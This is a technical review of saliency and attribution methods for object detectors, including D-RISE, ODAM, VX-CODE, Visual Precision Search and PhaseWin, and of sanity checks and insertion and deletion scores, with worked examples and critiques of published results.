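Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the main study on detectors, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They tested the two-stage Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, SSD512 and the newer EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO. The explanation methods were Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. For 15 images, they made separate maps for the class score and each edge of the box as they randomised the detector's weights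 in steps, starting from the output end.

For the class maps, they measured the change with structural similarity (SSIM), a standard index of how alike two images look. They also inspected the maps by eye and scored each combination of detector and method on six criteria. A combination gets +1 for each criterion it meets and −1 for each it fails:

1. The map from the randomised model does not look like the output of an edge filter.
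2. It does not highlight only the object in question.
3. It highlights more than one object.
4. Its texture differs from that of the original map.
5. It has no artefacts such as checkerboards or sharp parallel lines.
6. Its range of values has changed.

A combination that meets at least one criterion counts as passing and gets an extra point, so the highest possible total is 7.

With all four methods, EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 1 with both versions of Guided Backpropagation and 5 with both versions of Integrated Gradients. SSD lost points because its randomised maps traced edges. Faster R-CNN's maps showed a checkerboard pattern that persisted as the weights changed, which also kept the SSIM high for Guided Backpropagation. Faster R-CNN also failed in the example maps for the box edges.

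Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. The totals for SSD and EfficientDet-D0 fit this, since neither changed with the method. But on Faster R-CNN, the choice of method changed the total by four points, twice the gap between the other two detectors. The study was also unlikely to find large differences between methods, because all four use gradients and two are smoothed versions of the other two.

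EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, Guided Backpropagation has no gradients to block and behaves like a plain gradient map. Plain gradients passed the test on classifiers. The model's good result with Guided Backpropagation may therefore mean only that the missing ReLUs turned a bad method into a better one. This doesn't explain EfficientDet-D0's lead with Integrated Gradients, which works the same way on all three detectors.

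The pass mark is also very low. New weights will almost always change the range of a gradient map, which is enough to meet the sixth criterion. A combination could fail the other five criteria and still pass, with a total of −3. This may be why the paper's verdicts don't agree. Every method passes the weight test according to the results section, but Faster R-CNN fails it according to the captions, and the conclusion describes SSD's maps as insensitive to the weights. The totals are more informative than the verdicts, but they combine whether the map changed with whether the new map looks clean.

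The label test covered only one detector, a version of SSD trained to find debris in sonar images. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a second copy on random class labels and noisy box coordinates until it reached 80% mAP on its own training set. The maps for a chain and a drink carton differed clearly between the two copies, while others differed only in texture and intensity. They judged that no method failed, and suggested running the test separately for each class. In their conclusion, they say EfficientDet-D0 passed both tests, but the label test they reported did not include it.

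### Why DExT favours SSD

*DExT* covers the same three detectors and four methods, but uses deletion and insertion scores. Its abstract reports that SSD is explained more faithfully than the other detectors with every method, but the body of the paper qualifies this. No detector scored best on all the measures for both class and box decisions, and the paper concludes that no detector clearly provides better explanations. SSD still did best overall, and *DExT* suggests that SSD's simpler architecture may be one reason, but calls for more experiments.

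The two papers disagree about methods as well as detectors. On Faster R-CNN, *DExT* ranks plain Guided Backpropagation first, its smoothed version second, smoothed Integrated Gradients third and plain Integrated Gradients last. In the weight test, each version of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 point and each version of Integrated Gradients scored 5.

One reason is that a map can change completely with new weights and still rank the regions badly, so a method can do well on the weight test but poorly on deletion. Conversely, if Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges and the detector happens to rely on regions with strong edges, removing those regions will hurt the detection. The method would then score well on deletion even though its map would look much the same for any network.

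Deletion scores are also a poor way to compare detectors. Suppose that removing a random tenth of the image halves detector A's confidence in the left person but barely affects detector B's. Any map will then get a lower deletion area on A, because A is more fragile. *DExT* attributes a large gap in box scores between one-stage and two-stage detectors mainly to Faster R-CNN's region proposals, which are more sensitive than fixed anchors to changes in the box coordinates. This sensitivity is a property of the detector and would affect the scores of a meaningless map too. Without a random-order control on each detector, the result does not establish that SSD's explanations are more faithful. The weight test has a similar weakness, since a checkerboard comes from how a network's layers fit together and lowers the detector's score whichever regions the map ranks first.

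*DExT* also includes a milder version of the weight test, which tracks how the maps for an SSD detector change from random weights through training. The map for a chain was scattered at first and gradually concentrated on the chain. For a small hook, the maps before and after training differed much less. This supports testing each class separately, although the evidence is a visual check of ten images.

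### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail the weight test because of the images. Their example is a classifier of handwritten digits on a black background. Because the digit is the only thing in the picture, a random network responds mostly to it, and a map for either the trained or the random network should highlight it. The two maps could therefore look alike even if both are correct, and the method would fail the test.

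In their terms, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the tester uses. They therefore define the effect of training on the map for an image *x* as a sum over tasks:

effect(*x*) = Σₜ [map from the model trained on task *t* − map from a random model] × P(task *t*, given image *x*).

The original test uses only natural tasks, such as naming a digit. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones. In one experiment, they removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete images. In another, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso from the first and a baboon from the second, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps for a random network highlighted both objects. Guided Backpropagation and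 the plain gradient both passed.

They present these results as example images without scores, so the images show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training but don't establish that it does so reliably. They argue more broadly that a test both methods can pass gives no reason to prefer either.

The objection is weaker for detection in one respect, because COCO photographs usually contain several objects, much like the espresso and baboon pairs. In the photograph of two people, a map for the left person should leave out the second person, and a random network has not learned to separate them. The original problem would remain for a close-up of a single large object.

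A detector with random weights does not return a sensible box for the left person, so the tester has to decide which of its outputs to explain. In its training experiment, *DExT* used the same output unit that produced the detection after training. In a convolutional one-stage detector, that unit has a limited receptive field around its position, which is where the left person stands. Its gradient map would therefore tend to favour the left person even if the network had learned nothing about people. A useful control would be to explain the same unit on a photograph with only pavement at that spot.

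### Markers with a known answer

Randomisation tests show whether a map changes when the model changes, but not whether the map is correct. To test correctness, researchers can plant a cue in the training images and check whether the map highlights it.

Petsiuk and colleagues did this with their coloured dots, blue at the top left corner of the box for fire hydrants and yellow at the top right for stop signs. On normal images, mAP fell only for these two classes, which is evidence, independent of any heat map, that the detector relied on the dots.

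When they then moved the dot from the corner of a hydrant's box to inside it, the detector predicted a narrower box, so it was using the dot to place the box as well as to recognise the class. The average D-RISE map for hydrants also had a bright spot at the top left, which could have alerted a developer who didn't know about the dots.

The evidence for D-RISE consists of examples, with no count of how often the map highlighted the dot. In one example, the detector labelled a hydrant as a bottle. The main text attributes the error to the top of the hydrant, which resembles a bottle top, but the figure's caption attributes it to the dot. If the researchers who planted the dot can read the same map in two ways, this kind of test needs a numerical score.

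A map may also highlight a planted marker just because it stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this on classifiers that distinguish cats from dogs. They trained one set of networks on images with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second set on images with the watermark on half of each, and a third on images without it. The first set learned to rely on the watermark, as its score on a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 when the watermark still favoured dogs and 0.79 when it didn't.

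Five methods based on gradients or similar backward calculations highlighted the watermark in all three sets of networks. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had appeared mainly with dogs during training accounted for at most 3%. A highlighted watermark on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to use it as a shortcut.

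Some of these maps may still have been faithful. Clark and colleagues ask whether the watermark carried information about the class, while faithfulness concerns what the network responded to. The networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one, so the watermark affected them slightly. D-RISE may be less prone to this problem because it gives a region credit only for changes in the output, but Clark and colleagues did not test any masking methods. A control for the dots would be to show the same marked photograph to a detector trained without them. If the dot is still bright on that detector's map, a bright dot is not evidence of a learned shortcut.

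Even a good method probably finds planted cues more easily than natural ones. A dot is small, has sharp edges and sits apart from most of the object, so a single mask can remove it without hiding much else. The natural evidence for the left person may be spread over the outline, the clothes and the pavement, and several of these cues may substitute for one another, so hiding any one of them might change nothing. The tester also knows where the dot is and can recognise a success at once. Success with dots shows that a method can find an isolated cue, but it is weak evidence that the method can find cues that overlap or substitute for one another.

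### Regions that should get no credit

The opposite test looks for regions that do not affect the detector's output and checks that the map scores them zero. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2023), in *BSED*, ran this test on their own method, which divides the detector's output score among image regions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The Shapley value gives no credit to a "dummy", a feature that never affects the output.

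They covered randomly placed patches of 32 by 32 pixels, one at a time. If the output score changed by less than 0.005, the patch counted as a dummy. The dummy score is the average size of the credit that a map gives to such patches, so lower is better. These are the results for the one-stage detector YOLOv5s on a tenth of the COCO validation images:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Dummy score (lower is better) |
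|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.142 | 0.496 | 0.140 |
| D-RISE | 0.035 | 0.636 | 0.330 |
| BSED, one masking ratio | 0.037 | 0.642 | 0.0000025 |
| BSED, four masking ratios | 0.034 | 0.667 | 0.0000014 |

Most of BSED's apparent advantage over D-RISE, a factor of more than 100,000, comes from the units. Kuroki and Yamasaki explain in their appendix that subtracting one constant from the D-RISE map and dividing by another gives BSED with one masking ratio. The two maps rank every pixel in the same order, which is why their deletion and insertion scores nearly match.

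The subtraction is an improvement. D-RISE gives a region credit whenever it is visible and the detection survives, so even irrelevant pavement gets some. If the head has a value of 0.6 and the pavement 0.4, subtracting 0.4 leaves the pavement at zero, as a reader would expect. The division only makes the numbers smaller. BSED's values should add up to roughly the detector's output score, so an output of 0.7 spread evenly over 600 by 450 pixels gives each pixel about 0.0000026. A flat map, which explains nothing, would therefore get a dummy score close to BSED's. Dividing each dummy score by the average size of the values on the same map would make the comparison fairer.

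The test can also give wrong results when cues can replace each other. If the detector can find the left person from either the head or the legs, covering only one changes nothing, so the test counts both as dummies. But neither is a dummy in the Shapley sense, because each matters when the other is missing. A map that correctly credited both would score worse.

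## How do post-hoc methods explain a detection, and how well do they score?

Interchangeable cues distort some post-hoc explanations more than others, because the methods differ in how many regions they vary at once. D-RISE hides about half of the image at random. ODAM hides nothing and measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the features. VX-CODE and Visual Precision Search build up a set of regions in steps, rerunning the detector at each one.

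### D-RISE: averaging random masks

D-RISE needs only the image, the box and label to explain, and a way to run the detector. Petsiuk and colleagues compute the map as follows:

1. Draw a coarse grid of 16 by 16 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending neighbouring cells smoothly, and cut out an image-sized piece at a random offset. This is a mask *M*.
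3. Multiply the image by the mask, run the detector, and record the similarity *w* between the target and its best match.
4. Repeat with 5,000 masks and add them up, each multiplied by its similarity:

heat map = *w*₁*M*₁ + *w*₂*M*₂ + … + *w*₅₀₀₀*M*₅₀₀₀.

A region is bright if the detection tended to persist when the region was visible. Suppose the similarity for the left person is 0.8 whenever the head is visible and 0.2 otherwise, regardless of what else is visible. Of four masks, two show the head and the pavement, one shows the head and the torso, and one shows the torso and the legs. Adding up the similarities for the masks that show each region gives the head 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, the pavement 1.6, the torso 1.0 and the legs 0.2. The pavement comes second only because it happened to appear with the head twice. Using thousands of masks mostly evens out these coincidences, but some remain as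 bright speckles in the background. A finer grid makes the speckles worse unless the number of masks also increases.

The 5,000 runs took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on one graphics processor. The same runs serve every detection in the image, so an image with many detections takes little longer than one with few.

The cell size is a compromise too. In an example from *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023), the 16 by 16 grid suits a baseball bat better than the much larger person holding it. Zhao and Chan also found that D-RISE fails almost completely on CrowdHuman, a dataset with about 23 people per photograph and no other class. The brightest point of the D-RISE map fell inside the right box only 1.5% of the time, against 82.6% on COCO. Both tests used FCOS, a one-stage detector. Zhao and Chan blame the single class, and the matching rule could explain why it matters.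 With only one class score, the cosine similarity is always 1, so the match depends almost entirely on how much the boxes overlap. If the detector's low-confidence candidates also count, some box will probably overlap the target whatever the mask hides. The masks then all get nearly equal weights, and the map is mostly noise.

### Grad-CAM and ODAM: multiplying gradients and activations

Grad-CAM and ODAM use a feature map inside the network. The map consists of many channels, each a grid of activations that are high where the channel's pattern occurs. Both methods compute the gradient of an output *Y*, such as a class score, with respect to each activation. This gradient measures how much *Y* would change if the activation rose slightly.

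Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of each channel over all positions. Every channel *k* then has a single weight:

weight(*k*) = average over positions of gradient(*k*, position)

map(position) = Σₖ weight(*k*) × activation(*k*, position).

Averaging the gradients over positions is harmless if the output is a class score for the whole picture, but for a detection it discards which object was detected. Suppose one channel responds to people and has an activation of 5 at both the person on the left and a second person. The left person's detection score depends only on the left position, where the gradient is 0.4. The gradient at the second person is 0. The average over these two positions is 0.2, so Grad-CAM gives both people a value of 0.2 × 5 = 1.

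Zhao and Chan designed ODAM to skip the averaging. It multiplies gradient and activation position by position, adds up the channels, and sets negative totals to zero:

map(position) = max(0, Σₖ smoothed gradient(*k*, position) × activation(*k*, position)).

Without the smoothing, the left person gets 0.4 × 5 = 2 and the second person gets 0. The smoothing is a slight blur, adapted to the object's size, that reduces noise in the raw gradients. Zhao and Chan measured what share of the map's energy on objects falls inside the boxes of the wrong ones. With FCOS on COCO, the share was 77% for Grad-CAM, 71% for D-RISE and 35% for ODAM.

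*Y* can be any number the detector computes, so ODAM can produce one map for the class score and one for each edge of the box. In the examples that Zhao and Chan inspected, the class maps centred on the middle of the object, while the edge maps extended to its outline. FCOS predicts each edge as a distance, and a larger distance means a larger box, so the map for the bottom edge shows what moves that edge outward. Anything that reduces the distance has a negative product and disappears when ODAM sets negative totals to zero. If the detector stops the left person's box at the shoes because of the pavement below them, the map would leave out the pavement, but running ODAM on the negative of the distance would show it.

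ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per map, against roughly 3 minutes for the 5,000 masks of D-RISE on the same detector, but it needs access to the network's internals. Its gradients also describe only the effect of very small changes. If the head alone already gives a near-maximal score, the gradients at the legs may be close to zero, even though the legs would be enough for the detection without the head. The map also shows positions in a feature layer, each of which carries information from a wide receptive field.

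In crowds, ODAM's maps still spill over onto neighbours. Zhao and Chan therefore retrained the detector with two extra penalties to make maps similar for boxes on the same person and different for boxes on different people. On CrowdHuman, the share of the maps' energy on the wrong people fell from 56.9% to 51.3%, but on COCO the insertion score got worse, dropping from 50.3% to 46.7%. They suggest that keeping a map on one object conflicts with achieving a high insertion score, because such a map cannot show context.

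Zhao and Chan used the retrained detector's maps in non-maximum suppression, so that two strongly overlapping boxes both survive if their maps are very different. Average precision on CrowdHuman rose from 87.8 to 89.3 with FCOS and from 86.9 to 88.1 with Faster R-CNN. So the maps do contain information about which person a box belongs to, and this evidence doesn't depend on insertion or deletion. But these detectors had been trained to have distinct maps, so the result may not hold for ordinary detectors.

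### Shapley values, and two patches that only work together

To compute Shapley values for a detection, treat the regions of the image as the players of a game. The payoff *f*(*S*) is how well the detection survives when only the regions in the set *S* are visible. Imagine revealing all the regions one by one in a random order. The Shapley value of a region is the average rise in *f* at the moment the region appears, taken over all possible orders. With *n* regions, this equals

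value(*i*) = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that does not contain *i*.

Suppose the detector finds the left person only if both the head and the legs are visible. The similarity is 0.8 with both patches and 0 otherwise, so whichever patch is added second produces the whole rise of 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives each patch a Shapley value of 0.4.

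A method that reveals one region at a time would give both patches 0 and miss the evidence. A method that hides one region at a time would give each patch 0.8, for a total of 1.6, which is twice the score being explained. Neither result shows that the two patches depend on each other.

Shapley values don't show it either. Suppose instead that either patch is enough, so that the similarity is 0.8 with the head, 0.8 with the legs and 0.8 with both. Whichever patch is added first now produces the whole rise, and each Shapley value is again 0.4. To distinguish the two cases, Yamauchi and colleagues also use the interaction, which is the value of the two patches treated as one unit, minus the value of each when the other is absent.

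| Case | Rise from revealing one patch alone | Drop from hiding one patch alone | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patches needed | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Either patch enough | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

A heat map has one number per region, so a map of Shapley values would look the same in both cases.

Kuroki and Yamasaki's BSED applies Shapley values directly to detectors. Calculating them exactly would require running the detector on every possible set of regions, which means 2¹⁰⁰ runs for 100 regions, so BSED estimates them from random masks. The Shapley formula gives every set size the same total weight, from nearly empty images to nearly complete ones. Masks that always show half of the image cover this range poorly, which is presumably why BSED works better with four masking ratios than with one.

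Yamauchi and colleagues object that D-RISE and BSED capture only the individual contributions of regions. This is true of the finished maps, but less so of the calculation. With two patches and random masks, the average similarity in the "both needed" case is 0.4 when the head is visible and 0 when it isn't, so D-RISE would assign importance to the head. But the map doesn't show that the head contributed only when the legs were also visible.

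### VX-CODE: choosing patches by their joint effect

VX-CODE needs the same inputs as D-RISE and ranks image patches by importance. It starts from an empty image. At each step, it tries adding every group of *r* patches to those already chosen, runs the detector, and keeps the group that gives the highest similarity to the original detection. It measures similarity as D-RISE does, but without the objectness factor. A second version starts from the full image and removes the patches that lower the similarity most.

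In the two-patch example, with a group size of *r* = 1, the head, the legs and the pavement all score 0 at the first step, so the choice between them is arbitrary. With *r* = 2, VX-CODE tests the head and legs together and selects the pair at the first step. In an example from Yamauchi and colleagues, the search with single patches missed a mug's rim and handle, while the searches with *r* = 2 and *r* = 3 found them early.

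Larger groups take more computation. An image with 100 patches has 4,950 possible pairs at the first step alone. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore combine only the 30 patches that score highest individually, which leaves 435 pairs, and go back to single patches after choosing the first 10%. On DETR with *r* = 2, these shortcuts cut the time per explanation from 768 to 96 seconds, and the insertion score stayed about the same (0.917 before, 0.921 after). But the first shortcut can miss patches that matter only in combination, which pairs are meant to find. The head and the legs each score 0 alone, so they may not be among the 30 patches that VX-CODE combines.

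Yamauchi and colleagues present the choice at each step as maximising a sum of Shapley values and interactions. Their "self-context" Shapley value of a set *S* is *f*(*S*) − *f*(nothing), so the sum is the similarity minus a constant. The algorithm would be the same without the game theory, and they say they do not aim to approximate true Shapley values.

The joint effect of patches within a group also adds little to the score. On DETR with COCO photographs, the overall score was 0.851 with *r* = 1, 0.854 with *r* = 2 and 0.857 with *r* = 3, compared with 0.757 for the best competing method. Nearly all of the lead comes from the stepwise search, which tests each new patch together with the patches already chosen.

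### Visual Precision Search: restoring the detection with few regions

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, use a similar search with a different target. They first divide the image into about 100 superpixels, irregular regions that follow the edges in the picture. If *f*(*S*) is the highest product of IoU and class confidence that the detector reaches with only the set *S* visible, the search maximises

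*F*(*S*) = *f*(*S*) + [1 − *f*(everything except *S*)].

The "clue" term *f*(*S*) is high if the chosen regions are enough to restore the detection. The "collaboration" term in brackets is high if the detection fails without them. At each step, the search adds the region that raises *F* the most, until it has ranked all the regions. The regions added up to the point where the detection first returns form a small sufficient set, though not necessarily the smallest.

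The collaboration term solves VX-CODE's problem with single patches. In an example where the detection needs both the head and the legs, *F* is 0.2 with no patches chosen, because the intact image scores 0.8. Choosing the pavement leaves *F* at 0.2, but choosing the head raises it to 1.0, since the detection fails without the head. Adding the legs raises it to 1.8. The search therefore finds both patches without trying any pairs.

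When either patch is enough, however, *F* goes through the same values, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. The two terms respond differently in the two cases, but their sum does not show the difference.

The rule that turns the ranking into a heat map can also give an important region the same value as an irrelevant one. The first region gets a base value, and each later region gets the previous region's value minus the change in *F* when the new region is added. Chen and colleagues reason that a small change means the new region is about as important as the previous one. In the example, the head gets 0, the legs get 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the pavement, which changes nothing, also gets −0.8. After rescaling, the head is bright and the legs are as dark as the pavement. Insertion and deletion scores use only the order of the regions, so they cannot reveal this error.

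Ranking 100 regions requires testing 5,050 candidate sets, and each test takes two runs, one with the set alone and one with everything else. Chen and colleagues justify this step-by-step search with a classical theorem. The search reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value if *F* never decreases as regions are added and has diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to a set than to a smaller set inside it.

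Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that the theorem does not apply, because *F* can only have diminishing returns if the regions don't interact at all. This follows from a short calculation. If a region *e* joins first, *F* rises by

[*f*(*e*) − *f*(nothing)] + [*f*(everything) − *f*(everything except *e*)].

If *e* joins last, *F* rises by the same two brackets in the opposite order. So if the gain from *e* can never grow as the set grows, it can't shrink either, and *e* must contribute the same amount whatever else is visible. That isn't true of a detector that combines the head with the legs. The search may still find good sets, but they aren't guaranteed to be close to the best.

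### Scores from three sets of experiments

Zhao and Chan tested explanation methods on FCOS, using COCO objects that it had located with an IoU above 0.9. They tracked only the confidence score, filled removed pixels with random values, and reported the area under each curve as a percentage. ODAM scored 50.3 on insertion and 72.7 on deletion, D-RISE scored 43.4 and 73.4, and Grad-CAM scored 36.8 and 92.8. People also ranked the maps by how reasonable they looked, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They put ODAM first in 53.8% of cases and D-RISE first in 35.1%.

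Chen and colleagues tested five detectors on COCO, using scores that combine location and class. One of them, Grounding DINO, finds objects that the user describes in words. Each cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score.

| Detector | Grad-CAM | ODAM | D-RISE | Visual Precision Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 0.266 / 0.211 | 0.607 / 0.079 | 0.676 / 0.081 | 0.799 / 0.049 |
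| YOLOv3 | 0.628 / 0.287 | 0.733 / 0.277 | 0.752 / 0.189 | 0.867 / 0.141 |
| FCOS | 0.274 / 0.142 | 0.427 / 0.050 | 0.442 / 0.057 | 0.575 / 0.041 |
| SSD | 0.387 / 0.147 | 0.512 / 0.091 | 0.488 / 0.062 | 0.689 / 0.048 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.244 / 0.153 | 0.310 / 0.052 | 0.441 / 0.040 | 0.546 / 0.038 |

Yamauchi and colleagues used 1,000 detections for each combination of detector and dataset, chose those with class scores above 0.7, and tracked the similarity that VX-CODE maximises.

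| Method | DETR, COCO | Faster R-CNN, COCO | Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.535 / 0.311 | 0.648 / 0.293 | 0.684 / 0.276 |
| ODAM | 0.659 / 0.150 | 0.854 / 0.148 | 0.849 / 0.144 |
| D-RISE | 0.839 / 0.149 | 0.867 / 0.152 | 0.783 / 0.206 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.871 / 0.114 | 0.900 / 0.126 | 0.890 / 0.140 |
| VX-CODE, *r* = 1 | 0.904 / 0.053 | 0.912 / 0.072 | 0.827 / 0.067 |
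| VX-CODE, *r* = 3 | 0.909 / 0.052 | 0.922 / 0.067 | 0.850 / 0.063 |

Two results hold across all three sets of experiments. Plain Grad-CAM scores well below ODAM and D-RISE on insertion in nearly every comparison, as expected, because it averages over positions. Wherever the experiments included a search method, it had the lowest deletion score.

Whether ODAM or D-RISE scores better is much less certain. On FCOS, ODAM's insertion score was clearly better than D-RISE's in Zhao and Chan's tests, but slightly worse in Chen and colleagues' tests. One reason could be that ODAM explained the confidence score and Zhao and Chan tracked only that score, whereas D-RISE maps explain the class and the box together. This is not the whole reason, because D-RISE also had the better insertion score on FCOS when Chen and colleagues tracked the class alone (0.497 against 0.474). On Grounding DINO, ODAM scored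 far below D-RISE. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way the network mixes image and text, which affects the gradients.

Scores from different experiments are not directly comparable. Petsiuk and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.562 for D-RISE on YOLOv3 with COCO, while Chen and colleagues report 0.752 for the same method, detector and dataset. The gap is larger for Visual Precision Search on Grounding DINO, where Chen and colleagues report 0.546 for insertion and 0.038 for deletion, and Yamauchi and colleagues report 0.946 and 0.300. Yamauchi and colleagues use cosine similarity, which can stay high when confidence is low, and this probably raised both of their scores.

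In that test of 100 detections, VX-CODE beat Visual Precision Search, scoring 0.962 for insertion and 0.211 for deletion. But VX-CODE maximises the same similarity that the test tracked, while the published version of Visual Precision Search maximises IoU times confidence. The result may show only that VX-CODE's target matched the test's measure.

### Faster searches and better starting points

A search that retests all remaining regions at every step becomes slow as the number of regions grows, because doubling the regions roughly quadruples the runs. Gu and colleagues designed PhaseWin to reduce this cost while keeping the same target *F*. It works in phases:

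1. Test every remaining region once and choose the best. Its gain becomes the reference for the phase.
2. Sort the others by their gains. Regions close to the reference go into a pool, very weak ones drop out, and the rest wait for the next phase.
3. Retest only the top few regions in the pool and add those that still help.
4. When the gains fall too far below the reference, end the phase and start again.

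If the number of phases doesn't grow with the number of regions, the number of runs grows only in proportion to the regions. With 50 regions, PhaseWin roughly halved the number of runs. On ImageNet photographs that the classifier CLIP ViT-L/14 had labelled correctly, PhaseWin had an insertion score of 0.799 with 872 runs, compared with 0.824 with 1,736 runs for the full search. RISE, the classifier version of D-RISE, scored 0.636 with 5,000 runs. Gu and colleagues report that PhaseWin also stayed close to the full search on Grounding DINO and on Florence-2, a model that outputs its boxes as text.

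The loss is not always small. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, ran both searches with 64 regions on CLIP RN101, another classifier. The full search had an insertion score of 0.668 and PhaseWin 0.569. They argue that stepwise searches can go wrong at the beginning, when the evidence lies in several small regions that mean little separately. This is the two-patch problem again, and they offer two ways to choose a better starting set:

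- CoPAIR merges neighbouring regions into larger groups, tests each group, and then tests pairs of the best ones.
- TRACE tries many random sets of exactly *k* regions, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and makes the regions they contain more likely in the next round of sampling.

Either set can serve as the start of the full search or of PhaseWin. On CLIP RN101, starting with CoPAIR raised PhaseWin's insertion score from 0.569 to 0.669 and slightly reduced the number of runs, from 1,790 to 1,670. It raised the full search's score from 0.668 to 0.704 and cut the runs from 4,080 to 3,390. Starting with TRACE raised the full search's score on CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.843 to 0.868. Gu and colleagues tested these starting sets on classifiers and on language models that accept images, so the gains may not carry over to detectors, where the search has to preserve the box as well as the class.

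Deletion scores got worse, although insertion scores improved. On CLIP RN101, CoPAIR worsened PhaseWin's deletion score from 0.050 to 0.078, and TRACE worsened the full search's from 0.046 to 0.072. In these experiments, both methods chose their starting sets only by how well the visible regions restored the output, which is what insertion measures.

### Does a high insertion score mean anything for a search method?

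This pattern supports a more general objection, that a search method that maximises insertion and deletion scores will do well on them whether or not they measure faithfulness. The search runs the model on partly masked images and keeps the regions that give the best output. Insertion and deletion score the model's output on the same kind of images, with insertion rewarding high outputs and deletion low ones.

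Chen and colleagues provide good evidence for the objection, though they present it as support for their design. They ran their search on Grounding DINO with each term of *F* alone. The D-RISE row comes from the same COCO detections.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the clue term only | 0.537 | 0.080 |
| Search with the collaboration term only | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| Search with both terms | 0.546 | 0.038 |
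| D-RISE | 0.441 | 0.040 |

The clue term rewards what the insertion score measures, and the collaboration term rewards what the deletion score measures. With only one of these terms, the search beat D-RISE on the matching score and lost to it on the other. If the search were generally good at finding what the detector used, it should have done reasonably well on both scores with either term.

A method that optimises a score can still be beaten on it. On Faster R-CNN with PASCAL VOC, VX-CODE's best insertion score was 0.850, while SSGrad-CAM++ reached 0.890 without any search. VX-CODE takes the best step available each time, so a poor early choice can lead to a poor order overall. The scores therefore measure how well a search has worked, even if they give search methods an unfair advantage.

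A defender of search methods can reply that the search establishes a fact about the detector, which is that the selected regions are enough to restore the detection. Suppose the search finds that the left person's head, one shoulder and a strip of pavement restore the detection with a similarity of 0.9 when everything else is black. Anyone can check this by running the detector once on the masked image. The result doesn't depend on how the search found those regions or on what a heat map is taken to mean. On this view, the insertion score summarizes many such checks, and a high score isn't suspicious just because the search was designed to achieve it.

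The reply is correct, and such facts can be useful. Yamauchi and colleagues show a dog that DETR labelled as a bird, and VX-CODE's patches for the wrong label included the sky. A developer can learn from this that sky together with parts of the dog is enough to produce "bird", which suggests collecting training photographs of birds without sky. Chen and colleagues instead searched for regions that would lead Grounding DINO to the correct answer. For 69.7% of the misclassified COCO objects, the detector gave the right label at some point as the regions were revealed, compared with 50.3% when D-RISE set the order. For missed objects, the shares were 41.3% and 26.9%. Where the detector reached the right answer, it could recognise the object, but something in the rest of the image had interfered.

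But a sufficient set may not be what the detector used in the intact photograph. If the head and the legs are each enough for a detection, a search may return the head alone, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the legs don't matter. The set may also contain unnecessary regions. The search may have chosen the strip of pavement arbitrarily early on, and removing it from the set and running the detector again would show whether it is needed.

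A more serious problem is that the search chooses among thousands of masked images, and some combination of dark shapes and fragments may raise the score for reasons that play no part when the image is intact. The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find such a combination by chance. *TRACE*'s results on language models show how effective a search can be when it is given the desired output. Gu and colleagues report that a single mask corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers by the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, although the questions were about whether an object was in the picture and so had only two possible answers. The result shows that the masks can change answers, but not that the regions they hide caused the original mistakes.

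Two controls would help distinguish evidence from accident. One is to choose the regions using a black fill and then score them using a blurred or textured fill, so that a set that works only against black scores worse. The other is to run the same search with the target box on empty pavement. If a few patches of pavement can produce a confident "person" detection, then finding a few patches that restore the detection of the person on the left is weak evidence about how the detector found that person.

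Even a set that passes both controls describes only inputs and outputs. It shows that the head and the shoulder together are enough for the detection, but not whether the network recognised a face, matched an outline or compared the two parts.

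## What does a part-based detector reveal about its decision?

A part-based detector scores the parts of an object separately and combines the scores by a fixed rule. For the left person, it can give separate scores for the head, torso and legs. Masking experiments cannot recover these scores from outside the detector. How much the scores explain the decision depends on the rule and on the features used to compute them.

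### Deformable part models: a score that adds up

The best-known early example is the deformable part model, which Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues described in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (2010). Its model of a person has a coarse template for the whole object, called the root filter, and several finer templates for smaller regions, called part filters. Each filter is a grid of weights, and its response at a position is the sum of the weights multiplied by the image features under them. The features are histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of the directions in which brightness changes within a small patch.

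Each part has an ideal position relative to the root. Moving it away carries a cost, like stretching a spring, which is a quadratic function of the horizontal and vertical displacement. The score of a candidate is

score = root response + Σᵢ (response of part *i* − displacement cost of part *i*) + constant.

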